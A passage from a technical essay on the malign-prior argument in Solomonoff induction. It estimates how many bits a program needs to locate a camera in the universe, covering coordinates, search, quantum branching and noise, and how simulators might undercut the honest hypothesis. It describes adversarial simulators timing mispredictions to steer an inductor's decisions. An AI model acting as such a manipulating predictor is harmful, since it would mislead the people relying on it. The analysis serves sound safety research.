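The guarantee improves to a bound that grows only as a power of k when the predictable bits are labels that a program can compute from the rest of the data within a fixed time limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling colour films from black-and-white ones, which is easy although nobody has a simple theory of which films exist. For patterns that hold only with some probability, such as a bit that repeats the previous one nine times in ten, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves convergence for a variant of the predictor with access to a special kind of oracle. Whether the ordinary predictor also converges on such patterns remains open.

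A partial rule can therefore affect the inductor's predictions without modeling a world. But to compete with the honest hypothesis for weight, it has to print the whole feed, so it needs a table of the bits it doesn't predict. Hutter scores incomplete theories this way, adding the length of the table to that of the physics and the bridge rule. The comparison can omit bits that none of the theories predict, because they add the same length to each.

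The comparison therefore depends on how many bits per second the physics predicts and the partial rules miss. Suppose a set of rules saves a million bits by leaving out the world and the pointer, but misses one in every thousand bits that the physics gets right. At 10^7 bits a second, the table grows by 10,000 bits a second, and the saving is gone in 100 seconds. If the rules missed only one such bit a second, the saving would last about twelve days. Partial rules can thus have much of the weight early in a feed, but the physics overtakes them unless they predict nearly everything it does.

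### Truthful programs that are not the shortest

A program is truthful here if it keeps matching the real feed and nobody chooses its output to mislead the inductor. A program's length doesn't determine whether it is truthful. A program that computes the right physics with a thousand unnecessary instructions is truthful, and so is an observer-centred program that never computes the universe, as long as it keeps predicting correctly. An inaccurate program makes mistakes at arbitrary moments unless agents control it, in which case they time the mistakes for the decision that matters.

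The malign-prior argument thus depends on the length of the shortest truthful program of any form, and physics plus a bridge rule only sets an upper limit on that length. If a truthful shortcut saves d bits, the simulators' odds fall by a factor of 2^d. If the simulators had a 1,000-bit advantage, a shortcut that saved 1,000 bits would cancel it. If premise 1 is wrong in this way, the error can only favor truthful programs.

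Premise 1 therefore supports the rest of the argument only if every truthful shortcut saves much less than the gap. The premise is very secure against tables of sense data and partial simulations, which exceed any plausible length for the laws of physics by many powers of ten once the feed is long. It is much less secure at the scale of hundreds or thousands of bits, because nobody can estimate the length of the honest program that precisely. A search can find a shorter truthful program, but no general procedure can certify that none exists, because description length is uncomputable. A rival to the world-and-pointer form would have to be a remarkable discovery if the gap is millions of bits, but an unremarkable programming trick could be enough if the gap is a few hundred.

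## Bits needed to point to one camera in a large universe

According to Premise 2, the bridge rule is long. We need to estimate its length because the effect of any truthful shortcut also depends on it. The address is easier to estimate than the read-out rule, because its length depends mostly on the number of possible places. Chance events and quantum branching would complicate the count, so we assume for now that the laws and the initial state determine a single history, and a program only has to find the right spot in it.

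A k-bit address has 2^k possible values, so distinguishing N places takes log2 N bits. That is 3 bits for 8 places, about 10 for a thousand and about 20 for a million. If the places are equally likely, no coding scheme does better on average, because giving some places shorter addresses means giving others longer ones.

### Coordinates at several resolutions

The visible universe is about 93 billion light-years across and has a volume of about 3.6 × 10^80 cubic metres. The number of places in it depends on how finely one divides it.

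| Unit | Number of units | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized volume (1.4 litres) | 2.6 × 10^83 | 277 |
| Cube one centimetre wide | 3.6 × 10^86 | 288 |
| Cube as wide as an atom (10^−10 metres) | 3.6 × 10^110 | 367 |
| Planck volume (a cube one Planck length wide) | 10^185 | 615 |
| Video frame (1/30 of a second) since the Big Bang | 1.3 × 10^19 | 64 |
| Planck time since the Big Bang | 10^62 | 206 |

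The last figure is about four bits too high, because the universe is closer to 8 × 10^60 Planck times old. Specifying both a place and a time takes the sum of their bits, which is about 350 for a centimetre cube and a video frame, and about 821 for a Planck volume and a Planck time.

These numbers are small because logarithms grow slowly. Making the grid ten times finer in each direction of space adds about ten bits. The whole universe is probably much larger than the part we can see, but even if its volume were 10^100 times greater, the coordinates would need only about 332 more bits.

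The right resolution depends on the read-out rule. Suppose the rule includes a routine that can locate the sensor from any starting point inside the camera. A camera of one cubic centimetre contains about 2^327 Planck volumes, and the address of any of them will work. Each address has 615 bits and so a weight of 2^(−615), but their combined weight is 2^327 × 2^(−615) = 2^(−288), the same as that of one address at centimetre resolution. The full 615 bits are necessary only if the read-out rule must start from one particular Planck volume, in which case more than half of the bits specify a position inside the camera.

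### What the read-out rule adds

Finney's 2005 estimate fits the top row of the table. He thought locating a brain-sized piece of space would take about 300 bits. His total of under 1,000 bits covered the whole interpretation program, including the time, the size of the brain, the layout of its neurons and the faint traces at the Planck scale that distinguish a firing neuron from a resting one. The estimate was rough and assumed a universe about as large as the visible one, without quantum branching.

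Subtracting 300 bits for the place and 64 for the time from Finney's total leaves about 640 bits for everything else, which is 80 characters, or roughly one line of code. One line can't hold the layout of some 86 billion neurons, so the program would have to get the layout from the simulated brain, perhaps by tracing its connections. Even then, one line is very little code for getting from fundamental fields to neural firings. Finney's arithmetic for the place is sound, but his total looks too low.

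A camera is simpler than a brain, and parts of its read-out rule take few bits to specify. Giving its orientation to the nearest degree takes about 24 bits. Pixel spacing, exposure time and similar quantities take about ten bits each at three-digit precision, so thirty of them would take about 300 bits. The procedures take more, especially the one that defines an electron in terms of quantum fields and counts how many are in a pixel. Nobody has written that procedure down for the actual laws of physics, so any figure for its length is a guess.

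The guesses differ widely. Steiner thought that specifying a simple computer would take less than a few thousand bits and specifying a human about 10^8 bits, the amount of functional information in human DNA. The second figure is probably far too high for a program that computes the whole universe, because such a program already computes the genome. It could copy the description of a human from its own record, and would need extra bits only to specify where that description is.

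Kosoy and Appel think a bridge rule is probably longer than the laws of physics, but they don't give a number. They argue that impartial laws don't locate an observer or turn a wavefunction into pixels, which shows only that the rule adds something substantial. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also considers the objection that picking out a computer and describing its inputs can't take that many bits. Kosoy and Appel respond by discussing how much such a rule slows learning, but they don't count the bits.

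If Steiner's guess of a few hundred bits for the universe is correct, coordinates alone could be longer than the physics, so the bridge rule would almost certainly be at least as long as the physics. If physics takes 16,000 bits, as in Hutter's lower guess, even an address at the Planck scale covers only about 5% of that. The read-out rule would need another 15,000 bits to match the physics, which is about 1,900 characters, or one page of dense code. A page seems possible for a procedure that starts from quantum fields and ends with an ordered string of pixel values. The procedure could also take only a quarter of a page if it can reuse most of what it needs from the physics program. The length of the read-out rule is therefore uncertain by thousands of bits, compared with a few hundred for the address.

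### Finding the camera by search

A program can also locate the camera without coordinates, by searching the simulated universe for things of a certain type, listing them in some order, and taking the kth.

Hutter estimates the bits needed to locate one person by first listing all the stars that have ever existed in order of creation. There are about 10^11 × 10^11 stars today, and he multiplies by three to allow for earlier generations, so the Sun's position on the list takes about 75 bits. Picking the Earth out of eight planets takes 3 more bits, and picking one person out of 7 billion takes 33, for a total of 111. He adds that space and time coordinates would take more bits, though still very few.

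That comparison omits the search routine. The numbers on Hutter's lists are short because another part of the program has already identified the stars, planets and people. His address is 166 bits, or about 21 characters, shorter than the 277 bits needed for a brain-sized volume. A routine that could identify a star, a planet and a person in a raw record of quantum fields would surely be longer than that. The omission doesn't harm Hutter's case for modern cosmology, but counting the whole search routine, coordinates probably take fewer bits than his method.

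Searching for the camera adds little code when the program already needs a routine that recognizes it. A read-out rule that follows a moving camera by looking for matter "with the same structure" already tests for that structure, so applying the test to the whole universe takes only a loop and a counter. The line between address and read-out rule is then somewhat arbitrary, because the same code serves both.

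A program can also combine the two methods by finding a landmark and giving coordinates relative to it. Finding the Sun in Hutter's list takes 75 bits, and giving a position to the nearest centimetre within a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit takes another 133. The total is 208 bits, compared with 288 for coordinates in the whole visible universe. That total leaves out the routine for listing stars, so the landmark shortens the program only if the routine takes fewer than 80 bits, or ten characters. A good landmark is close to the camera and can be found with a very short routine. Most things that are easy to define in terms of fundamental physics, such as very dense or very hot regions, are either far from any camera or so common that picking one out takes a long number.

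### A toy universe

Suppose a universe has 2^40 (about a trillion) cells. Its laws place cameras in 2^10 (1,024) of them and completely determine each camera's data stream, and each stream is different. A program for one of these streams contains the laws, an address and a read-out rule. The laws and the read-out rule are the same for every camera, so only the address matters here.

Specifying one of the 2^40 cells by its coordinates takes 40 bits. Alternatively, a 25-bit routine could go through the cells in order and list those that contain a camera, and a 10-bit number could then pick one camera from the list, for a total of 35 bits. This search program is five bits shorter than the coordinate program, so it has 2^5 = 32 times the weight. The inductor adds the two weights, and the coordinate program contributes only about 3% of the sum.

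Search is shorter here because cameras are rare. There is one camera for every 2^30 cells, so listing only cameras saves 30 bits of coordinates, while the search routine adds 25. In general, in a universe of N cells with K cameras, search is shorter when the routine is under log2(N/K) bits. If this universe had 2^20 cameras, search would take 25 + 20 = 45 bits and coordinates would still take 40.

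Doubling the universe at the same density of cameras gives 2^41 cells and 2^11 cameras. If the new half contains new streams, every address needs one more bit, and the program lengths rise to 41 and 36 bits. If the new half repeats the old one exactly, addresses still need the extra bit, but each stream occurs twice, so two programs of each kind print it. Two 41-bit programs have the same total weight as one 40-bit program, and two 36-bit programs have the same total weight as one 35-bit program, so the stream's total weight doesn't change.

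| Universe | Coordinates | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 2^40 cells, 2^10 cameras | 40 | 35 |
| Doubled, with new streams in the new half | 41 | 36 |
| Doubled, with the old streams repeated | 40 | 35 |
| Doubled, with the new half empty | 41 | 35 |
| Original size, with twice as many cameras, all with different streams | 40 | 36 |

The number of bits needed to point to a camera depends on how common copies of its stream are among the cells or cameras being indexed, not on the size of the universe alone. With coordinates, it is the logarithm of the number of cells per copy of the stream. With search, it is the length of the routine plus the logarithm of the number of listed cameras per copy. Adding empty space therefore increases only the bits needed for coordinates, and adding cameras with other streams increases only the bits needed for search.

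Under Finney's theory, a larger universe gives each observer less weight, so people should expect to live in one no larger than necessary. Since ours is enormous, he inferred that a universe probably has to be this large to produce intelligent life at all, and that civilizations are extremely rare. But the size penalty is weak. If a universe has a thousand times the volume and the same number of observers, locating one of them takes ten extra bits, and laws that are ten bits shorter make up for that. Our universe could therefore be much larger than it needs to be, as long as any law that made a smaller one would take slightly more bits to write.

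### Large and slow observers

Locating an observer by coordinates has the odd consequence that an observer with physically larger parts gets more weight, as Dai noticed in his original proposal. He imagined an AI running on a computer in a Newtonian universe, and a program that simulates the universe and then extracts the AI's state from the computer's memory. If the memory elements were twice as large, the program would need less precision to find them, so it could be shorter and the AI's state would get more weight. Finney added that the same must hold for time, because each state of a slower observer lasts longer and is easier to find.

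The size of the effect depends on how many addresses work. If the toy universe's camera filled eight cells instead of one, and the read-out rule could start from any of them, the coordinates would take 37 bits instead of 40. A real camera ten times as large in each direction has a thousand times the volume, which saves about ten bits, and holding each frame ten times as long saves about three more. Going from a phone's camera of one cubic centimetre to an instrument of one cubic metre saves 20 bits, which multiplies the weight by about a million. But 20 bits is a small part of a 350-bit address and an even smaller part of the whole bridge rule.

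Finney used a thought experiment to argue that a computer's size should matter, though he at first thought it obviously shouldn't. Two computers run the same program in step, and wires of adjustable resistance join each point in one circuit to the corresponding point in the other. When the wires insulate, there are two computers, and when they conduct perfectly, there is in effect one computer with circuits twice as thick. Since the resistance can be changed gradually, it would be strange for the weight to jump somewhere in between. So if two copies weigh twice as much as one, a single computer of double size should too.

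Christiano made a similar point about a computer two atoms thick that splits into two computers, each one atom thick. There are as many addresses before the split as after it, so the total weight stays the same. Carlsmith objected that this assumes addresses pick out atoms or points of space. A program that lists computers would find one before the split and two afterwards, so the weight would double whatever the thickness of the circuits. Likewise, finding the eight-cell camera in the toy universe by search still takes 35 bits if the routine counts it as a single camera. The advantage of large observers therefore comes from using coordinates. Search reduces or removes it, and nobody knows which kind of address the shortest program for a real camera uses.

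The consequence is more troubling when the weights stand for a person's chances of being one observer rather than another, as they do in UDASSA. Finney accepted that moving one's mind to a small, fast computer would then be like taking a large risk of dying. For an inductor that only predicts its feed, the effect changes the length of one program by a few bits.

### Whether the cost grows with the number of observers

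Some people have argued that the number of bits needed to point to one observer grows with the logarithm of the number of observers in the universe. Others find this implausible, because a universe doesn't contain a numbered list of its observers. On their view, a hypothesis only has to include the equivalent of "my camera is here", and the length of that statement doesn't depend on how many observers exist elsewhere.

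The usual reply is that specifying "here" takes enough bits to distinguish all the places it could mean. If observers are spread through space at a constant density, three more bits of coordinates (one for each dimension) cover eight times the volume, and so eight times as many observers. The coordinates therefore lengthen at the same rate as the numbers in a directory of observers would.

The reply is correct if the density of observers stays constant. It fails when observers are added to the same space, because coordinates then still take 40 bits, as the last row of the toy table shows. With any method, if a universe contains n different streams, n programs must print them, and their addresses take at least log2 n bits on average, which is 10 bits in the toy universe. Coordinates usually take far more bits than this minimum, since most places contain no camera, so a moderate increase in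 the number of observers need not change their length.

A related dispute concerns copies that share one stream. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, two physical theories are equally simple and fit the evidence equally well, but the second implies a trillion times as many observers. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells the physicists to skip the experiment that would decide between the theories, because the second is already a trillion times as likely. Suppose the first theory implies one camera with the inductor's feed and the second implies a trillion. Would the inductor also consider the second theory a trillion times as likely?

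The second theory has a trillion programs, one for each copy, and each program needs a number of about 40 bits to pick out its copy. Those bits reduce each program's weight by a factor of about 2^40, or roughly a trillion, which offsets the number of programs. The two theories end up with about equal weight, so someone using Solomonoff induction would want the experiment.

A program that points to copy number k has to mark where the number ends, because otherwise the computer can't distinguish the end of a short number from the middle of a long one. One simple code puts a run of zeros in front of each number to show how many digits follow, so that k takes about 2 log2 k + 1 bits. Copy number 1 then gets half of the weight, and all the other copies share the other half, however many there are. A universe with endless copies would therefore have at most twice the weight that its first copy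 has alone. One attempt at this calculation got a different answer because it left out the marker. It assumed that copy number k needs only log2 k bits, which gives it a relative weight of 1/k. For a trillion copies, these weights add up to about 28, which would favour the second theory by 28 to 1.

So the number of copies alone gives a theory at most a constant advantage. A stream takes fewer bits to specify when its copies make up a larger share of the places or things that an address could pick out.

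### Infinite universes

The locations in an infinite universe cannot all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite, and the weights of all programs can add up to at most 1. Some locations must therefore have more weight than others, and the weights must eventually become arbitrarily small.

Hutter shows that places in an infinite, continuous space-time can still have finite addresses, because every point whose coordinates are fractions can have its own whole number. With any sensible numbering outward from a chosen origin, a region twice as far away in space takes about three more bits to specify and gets about an eighth of the weight. Each time the distance doubles, there are eight times as many such regions, so their total weight stays nearly the same. The extra bits that mark the length of each number make these totals shrink slowly, which keeps their sum finite.

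A stream that occurs at a fixed density therefore takes about as many bits to locate in an infinite universe as in a finite one. If the toy universe's 2^40 cells repeated forever in every direction, one copy of the stream would lie in the block nearest the origin, and its address would take 40 bits plus a handful to show how long the address is. Finney reached a similar result with a different method, which counts the fraction of a finite region that the copies of an observer occupy and then lets the region grow without limit. He was uneasy that the address method seemed to give one point of space more weight than any other, which didn't seem very physical to him.

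Carlsmith objects to these unequal weights even in small, finite cases. He imagines a million identical people in numbered rooms and a computer that reads programs written in three equally likely symbols (0, 1 and an end marker). The number 1 takes one binary digit and the number 10 takes four, so the person in room 1 gets 3^3 = 27 times the weight of the person in room 10, although only their room numbers differ. In a second case, one person wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, without remembering the other waking. The weights are 3 to 1 in favor of room 1, so at each waking the person should accept a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2, since the expected gain is $5. The person accepts both times and always loses $40 in total.

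The example exaggerates, as Carlsmith acknowledges, because the shortest program probably doesn't use the numbers on the doors. The inductor also counts programs that write every room number with the same number of digits and so treat the rooms alike. In a finite universe, very few cameras can have an address much shorter than the uniform one. In an infinite universe, the inequality is unavoidable because, as Carlsmith grants, any well-behaved set of probabilities over infinitely many people must favour some of them. Which ones the inductor favours depends on the origin and the numbering that are simplest for U.

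## What chance events and quantum branching add

An address of a few hundred bits is enough when the laws and the initial state determine a single history, but physics doesn't seem to work that way. A radioactive atom decays at a moment that no law predicts, and under the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics each possible outcome happens in its own branch. One might therefore expect a far longer bridge rule, because locating an observer in a big, high-entropy universe would take a longer address.

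The phrase "high-entropy universe" can mean three things here. The universe may contain a great many places. It may start in a random state, with its matter arranged in a pattern that no short program describes. Or it may start simply and then go through very many chance events, each of which splits it into branches under the many-worlds reading. Random beginnings and chance events seem to add many more bits than size does, because listing n random outcomes takes n bits, while specifying a position among n places takes only log2 n.

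### Finney's many-worlds problem

While estimating the length of a program for a brain in 1999, Finney noticed that chance could undermine the argument for simulating a whole universe. Events that force a quantum outcome may occur billions of times a second, in billions of places per centimetre. Assuming 10^80 particles and a universe 10^18 seconds old, he put the total number of events at "much more" than 10^100.

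Finney saw three ways for a program to handle these events. It could produce the outcomes with a software random number generator, but the chance of repeating the accidents that led to human beings was "virtually nil". It could contain a table of the outcomes, but the table would be vastly longer than even the highest estimate for the brain itself. Or it could simulate every branch and need no random outcomes. He thought 10^7 bits would probably be enough for that, but the program would then have to find the brain among more than 10^100 universes. His answer at the time was to let the program search the branches for a match to a stored template.

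The problem returned in 2005, after Finney had adopted Dai's interpretation program. He thought that one observer-moment occupied about 1/2^1000 of a universe without branching, but more like 1/2^(2^100) of a universe that split every picosecond or nanosecond. An address for so small a share has 2^100 bits, or about 1.3 × 10^30, some 600 times the number needed to record every molecule in a brain. That address would be much longer than a program that quotes the observer-moment, so a many-worlds universe could contribute almost nothing to anybody's weight. Finney credited this objection to Dai.

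Over two months he considered several ways out, none of which he liked much. He could reject many-worlds, but then a theory on which every computable universe exists would count against the existence of other quantum branches, and he knew of no rival interpretation that was truly coherent. He also assumed that a program for a universe with a single random history would need one random bit for every quantum event, so rejecting many-worlds would help only if a pseudorandom generator with a short seed produced the apparent randomness. Every accident in history, including which sperm cell produced each of us, would then follow from a small number fixed before the big bang, and the universe would be as predetermined as it is in Newtonian physics.

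His other two suggestions kept the branches. One was that most of them might contain the same people, which would make our existence much more inevitable than it seems. The other was that the branches might have some structure that allows a far shorter address, although he had only "the barest speculations" about what that structure might be.

### Steiner's Geiger counter

Steiner's comparison of program lengths ran into the same difficulty. He pictured himself as a computer with a simple architecture and some complicated memories. Instead of describing the memories, the program can use a pointer to pick him out from everything else in the universe with the same architecture. The length of the pointer depends on how many such things exist with different memories. Steiner found that number hard to estimate in a quantum multiverse, but remarked that 10^8 bits is only a few person-years of listening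 to a Geiger counter, or of seeing with an eye that can respond to single photons. That is about one random bit a second for three years.

A commenter objected that specifying a place and time in the visible universe takes only several hundred bits, even at the Planck scale, so the pointer should be short compared with the description of the observer. Steiner replied that this was right for a classical universe but not for a quantum one, where the program must also specify the branch.

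Their figures differ by a factor of about 100,000. The gap can be closed by asking which of these bits count toward program length under the universal prior.

### A derivation from the definition of the prior

The answer follows from reading M(x) as the chance that a randomly programmed computer prints x.

Let R be the first c bits of a program. R contains the laws of physics, the read-out rule and an instruction to read more bits from the input tape for each chance event. When an event has two equally likely outcomes, R reads one bit to choose between them. When an event has a probability of 1/3, R can read two bits, use three of the four possible patterns, and read two more bits if the fourth comes up. R chooses the address in the same way.

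Let r be the string of further bits that R has read by the time it has printed x. Each complete program consists of R followed by some r, and has c + |r| bits. The total weight of all the programs of this kind that print x is

Σ 2^(−(c + |r|)) = 2^(−c) × Σ 2^(−|r|) = 2^(−c) × P(x),

where P(x) is the probability that R prints x when the rest of the tape is random. This is the weight of a single program with a length of

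c + log2(1/P(x)) bits.

Suppose an atom in a distant galaxy may or may not decay, with no effect on the camera. R reads a bit to decide whether it decays, which halves the weight of each program. But there are now two programs, one for each outcome, and both print x, so their total weight is the same as before. With 10^100 such events, each program becomes 10^100 bits longer and the number of programs grows by a factor of 2^(10^100), so the total weight is still unchanged. The table that Finney feared therefore doesn't reduce the total weight, apart from the entries that affect whether R prints x. A random initial state works the same way, except that R reads those bits at the beginning.

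Dai had described such a program on the same mailing list in December 2000. He compared a prefix that reads its random outcomes from the tape with one that treats the rest of the tape as a pseudorandom generator. Each random history has a tiny weight, but there are so many more of them that the two factors cancel. The prefix that reads its outcomes from the tape is probably a little shorter. Dai was criticizing a prior proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, under which every random bit cuts the weight by a factor of four. Under that prior the two factors don't cancel and all apparent randomness is probably fake, so one could in theory compute the history of the universe from a tea leaf. The universal prior does not have this consequence. A generator with a 20-bit seed can produce about a million different streams, and the chance that one of them matches 100 truly random bits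 is about 2^(−80).

The derivation also removes Finney's reason for rejecting many-worlds. A program that computes the complete quantum state still has to print one stream, so at each reading it must choose a result and set aside the parts of the state that disagree with it. A program for a theory in which the other outcomes never happen does almost the same thing. The two programs have nearly the same length and give x the same probability, so an inductor has almost no basis for preferring either.

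### The toy universe with noise

In the toy universe of 2^40 cells, 2^10 cameras and a 25-bit search routine, the laws determined every stream. Now suppose each camera's stream is 100 truly random bits, drawn independently, and let x be one camera's stream.

A program that picks a cell at random lands on a camera with probability 2^(−30), and that camera's noise is x with probability 2^(−100). P(x) is therefore 2^(−130), which adds 130 bits to the laws and the read-out rule. With the search routine, the program can read any camera on the list. That camera's noise is x with probability 2^(−100), so this adds 25 + 100 = 125 bits.

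Both totals are ten bits lower than the 140 and 135 obtained by adding the 100 bits of noise to the earlier 40 and 35. Any of the 1,024 cameras could have produced x, and the sum contains programs for all of them, which together have 1,024 times the weight of one.

Finney's table gives the same answer when the weights of all the programs that print x are added up. Each program contains 102,400 bits of noise for the 1,024 cameras, and a cell's coordinates bring its length to 102,440 bits. The program can read x from any of the 2^10 cameras. That camera's 100 table entries must match x, but the other 102,300 can be anything, so 2^102,310 programs print x. Each has a weight of 2^(−102,440), so their combined weight is 2^(−130).

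| Toy universe | Coordinates | Search |
|---|---|---|
| The laws determine every stream | 40 | 35 |
| Each stream is 100 bits of noise | 130 | 125 |
| The same with twice as many cells and cameras | 130 | 125 |

Doubling the size of the noisy universe does not make x less probable, because a randomly chosen cell is just as likely to hold a camera as before, and the camera is just as likely to print x.

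Even a deterministic universe approaches the same limit if it is large enough. Suppose it has 2^200 cells and 2^170 cameras, whose streams look random. Each 100-bit pattern then turns up in about 2^70 cameras. There are 2^130 cells for each copy of x, so specifying the coordinates takes 130 bits. A larger universe needs a longer address only while it is too small to contain most of the streams its cameras could produce. Beyond that point, adding space or branches doesn't change the length of the address.

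### Noise that every program must produce

Of the 130 bits in the noisy toy universe, 100 describe the noise in x, and any rival program has to produce the same noise. A rival fixed before the cameras start spreads a total weight of at most 1 over the 2^100 possible streams. The chance that the stream that actually occurs gets more than 2^k times an equal share is therefore at most 2^(−k). For example, the chance of saving ten bits on the noise is no more than about one in a thousand.

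The 100 bits therefore count toward the length of a program that quotes the feed, a program that models only part of the world, and a program whose agents copy the feed from a simulation (leaving aside how those agents choose a target). These bits cancel when the inductor compares two of these programs. Only the remaining 30 bits, or 25 with search, come from the bridge rule.

A real camera produces much more noise than this. Light reaches a pixel as separate photons at random times. If a pixel frees an average of 10,000 electrons per exposure, the actual number typically differs from that by about 100, and a sensor that counts every electron records about 8.7 random bits per pixel. With a million pixels and 30 frames a second, an uncompressed feed contains about 260 million random bits per second, so the camera collects Steiner's 10^8 random bits in less than half a second. If only the honest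 hypothesis had to account for these bits, its weight relative to any rival would halve 260 million times a second.

Steiner's Geiger-counter clicks are noise of this sort. They distinguish one version of him from another because he remembers them, or because they changed what he later saw and did, so any program that outputs his memories must include them. His 10^8 bits are a reasonable guess at the amount of random information in a person's data, and the commenter's few hundred bits are a reasonable estimate of the address that remains after this shared information cancels out. Steiner reasoned similarly elsewhere in the same post. He imagined data from a machine more powerful than any computer and concluded that, because the data would look like noise to every ordinary program, it would lengthen all of them by the same amount.

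A reader commenting on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, an early post by Christiano on weighting experiences by description length, compared pointing into a branch to finding a book in the Library of Babel, which contains every possible book. As with the program that counts forever, a book's location takes as many bits to write down as its text. The comparison is right for a book of pure noise. But a camera feed also has regularities, such as objects that keep their shape and fall when dropped. The laws of physics produce these in every branch, so the address doesn't have to specify them.

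Some accidents of history leave traces in the feed too. A camera that films a page of English records the outcome of many chance events, and a program starting from the big bang must read many random bits before it reaches a world containing that page. Any rival that prints the page must also specify it. By the same argument as for pure noise, no rival fixed in advance is likely to do much better than the true probabilities on streams drawn from them.

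Finney's figure of 2^100 bits is too large to be a measure of chance in the data. He thought that an observer-moment must contain at least gigabytes of information. One gigabyte is 8 × 10^9 bits, and a string of that length has an average surprise of at most 8 × 10^9 bits, however many branches there are. His figure is about 10^20 times larger. Unless brains are unimaginably rare, the excess comes from treating branches as different addresses when they differ only in details that the observer-moment doesn't contain.

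### Coin flips and the universal prior

The derivation lets R sample quantum events with their true probabilities. The Born rule gives them by squaring the size of the amplitude that quantum mechanics assigns to each outcome. Some people have doubted that an inductor would settle on these probabilities.

*Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* imagines an observer who has watched a million fair-looking quantum coin flips. By the Born rule, every sequence of the next thousand flips is equally likely. The post argues that Solomonoff induction should not treat them as equally likely, because every program that fits the data must already encode the million past flips, and a short program can continue them with a thousand heads. The best hundred such programs should outweigh everything else in the sum. Since real quantum flips pass every known test of randomness, the universal prior would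 have to be wrong. A companion post, *Born rule or universal prior?*, makes the same point using description length. The Born rule implies that the result of a million quantum coin flips takes about a million bits to describe, while the prior supposedly implies substantially fewer.

Readers replied that a fair coin is a very simple hypothesis. A program that copies its remaining input to its output gives equal probability to all sequences of the same length, and an inductor fed fair flips converges on those predictions with probability 1. A program that switches to heads after n flips must also encode when the switch happens, which usually takes about log2 n bits.

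For a million flips, that is about 20 bits. If the instruction to print heads takes another 10 bits (an invented figure), the switching programs have about 2^(−30), or a billionth, of the weight of the programs that keep copying. This comparison includes all 2^1000 ways of continuing to copy for a thousand flips, which together have the same weight as the copying program had before those flips.

The objection is partly right. The inductor gives a thousand heads a probability of about 2^(−30), where the Born rule gives 2^(−1000), so it hugely favours that sequence over any other one somebody could name. But a probability of one in a billion is far too small to show up in tests on real coins. One participant pointed out that some numbers have very short descriptions, so the inductor would give more weight to a switch after a round number of flips. That is true, but the weights of all possible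 switching times add up to a fixed total, so most of them must be very small. Another participant noted that an agent whose theories could refer to "now" could describe an immediate switch in a constant number of bits. An inductor's programs cannot refer to "now", because each one prints the feed from its first bit.

The objector reopened the question years later, arguing that convergence holds only in the limit. A person could flip a coin about as many times as there are bits of information in a brain, then look for a short program that reproduces the result. Failure to find one would be evidence against the universal prior. The reply was that anyone who then moves towards the fair-coin hypothesis must have started with a mixture of that hypothesis and the universal prior, and such a mixture is itself a universal prior. The objector conceded that "my argument doesn't work". He had treated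 the prior as a mixture of programs that each print one infinite sequence, which left out the combined weight of the many programs that print only finite ones. Finney made a similar mistake, because he also judged a large family of programs by the length of a single member.

### Where the squares come from

Why the probabilities should be squares of amplitudes is a separate question. In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, Christiano hoped that program lengths would explain the rule. He suggested that the number of ways to specify an observer-moment, given the quantum state, might be proportional to the square of the relevant amplitude. He promised to report on the calculation and said that he would tentatively reject this version of the multiverse if the calculation failed. A commenter suggested that pointing to an observer takes one more bit after each split, but this is correct only for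 even splits. An outcome with probability 0.64 adds 0.64 bits, and its alternative, with probability 0.36, adds 1.47.

Christiano later put the rule into the program instead. One version of the read-out picks a configuration of the world with probability proportional to the squared amplitude, and another uses the amplitude itself. The inductor learns from the data which version is right, as it would learn any other law.

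Suppose the two outcomes of a measurement have amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6. Squaring the amplitudes gives probabilities of 64% and 36%, while rescaling the plain amplitudes to add up to 1 gives about 57% and 43%. If the squaring rule is right, each measurement favours it by 0.014 bits on average, so it would overtake the plain-amplitude rule after about 7,100 measurements even if that rule were 100 bits shorter. A rule that counts the two branches equally does worse, falling behind the squaring rule by 0.057 bits per measurement. The squaring rule probably needs less code anyway, because the Schrödinger equation keeps the sum of the squares constant. The sum of the plain amplitudes changes, so a program that used them would have to rescale at every moment.

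A reader of that later post objected that Christiano had not derived the Born rule. This is true, but he didn't claim to, and he said that the choice of squares is as mysterious as the choice of any other law. *An Algorithmic Interpretation of Quantum Probability* (Randall, 2014) also frames the rule with Solomonoff's ideas but offers no new proof. It relies on Gleason's theorem, which shows that under certain assumptions squared amplitudes are the only consistent probabilities. A derivation would matter to philosophers of physics, but it would barely change the length of the bridge rule. The program would still need instructions for computing the squares and drawing a result, and these should take few bits compared with a procedure for finding pixels in a quantum field.

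### How rare cameras lengthen the address

Chance can still make an address longer by making cameras rare. Suppose the toy universe contains cameras in only one history out of 2^20, because something like life has to arise first. A program that draws a history and a cell at random now needs 150 bits, 20 more than before. Nobody knows how likely life is in our universe, so the increase could be much larger. If a region the size of the visible universe has one chance in 10^1000 of ever containing a camera, coordinates take about 3,300 extra bits.

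Search limits this increase. The program can draw a history, look through it for a camera and, if there is none, discard it and draw another. The discarded bits don't reduce the total weight, because the sum includes every possible sequence of failures and Solomonoff induction doesn't penalize running time. In the toy universe the search program still needs only 125 bits, plus a few for the instruction to try again. The template Finney proposed in 1999 would have worked in much the same way, but it described a whole brain.

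The routine has to be fairly specific. If it accepts every device that records light, it will list telescopes and photocopiers along with cameras. If only one listed device in 1,024 has the format of x, the program needs ten more bits. A stricter routine avoids those bits but takes more code.

A big, high-entropy universe therefore lengthens the address only to the extent that cameras are both rare and hard to recognize. Neither the number of branches nor the total amount of randomness in the universe matters in itself. Chance is no reason to expect a bridge rule of 10^8 or 2^100 bits. If Premise 2 needs a bridge rule much longer than coordinates in a single history, the extra length must come mainly from the code that recognizes a camera and decodes its output.

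## How much of the cost the simulator hypothesis escapes

According to Premise 3, a simulator hypothesis produces the camera's feed while avoiding most of the length of the bridge rule. Under the honest hypothesis, the bridge rule consists of a few hundred bits of address plus read-out code that may run to thousands of bits. But the inductor's odds depend only on the difference in length between the two programs, so any of these bits that the simulators' program must also contain cancel out. Random noise in the feed lengthens both programs equally. The simulators' program also needs a place to read from and a rule for decoding the data, and something must lead the simulators to copy this camera rather than another.

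### Writing where a short program reads

Christiano argues that the simulators can make their data easier to extract than a camera's. Engineers design a camera to take good pictures, without considering the program that computes the physics, so nothing makes the camera's position or data format easy for that program to read. The simulators can look for the simplest ways to extract bits from their own physics and put their data where those methods would read it.

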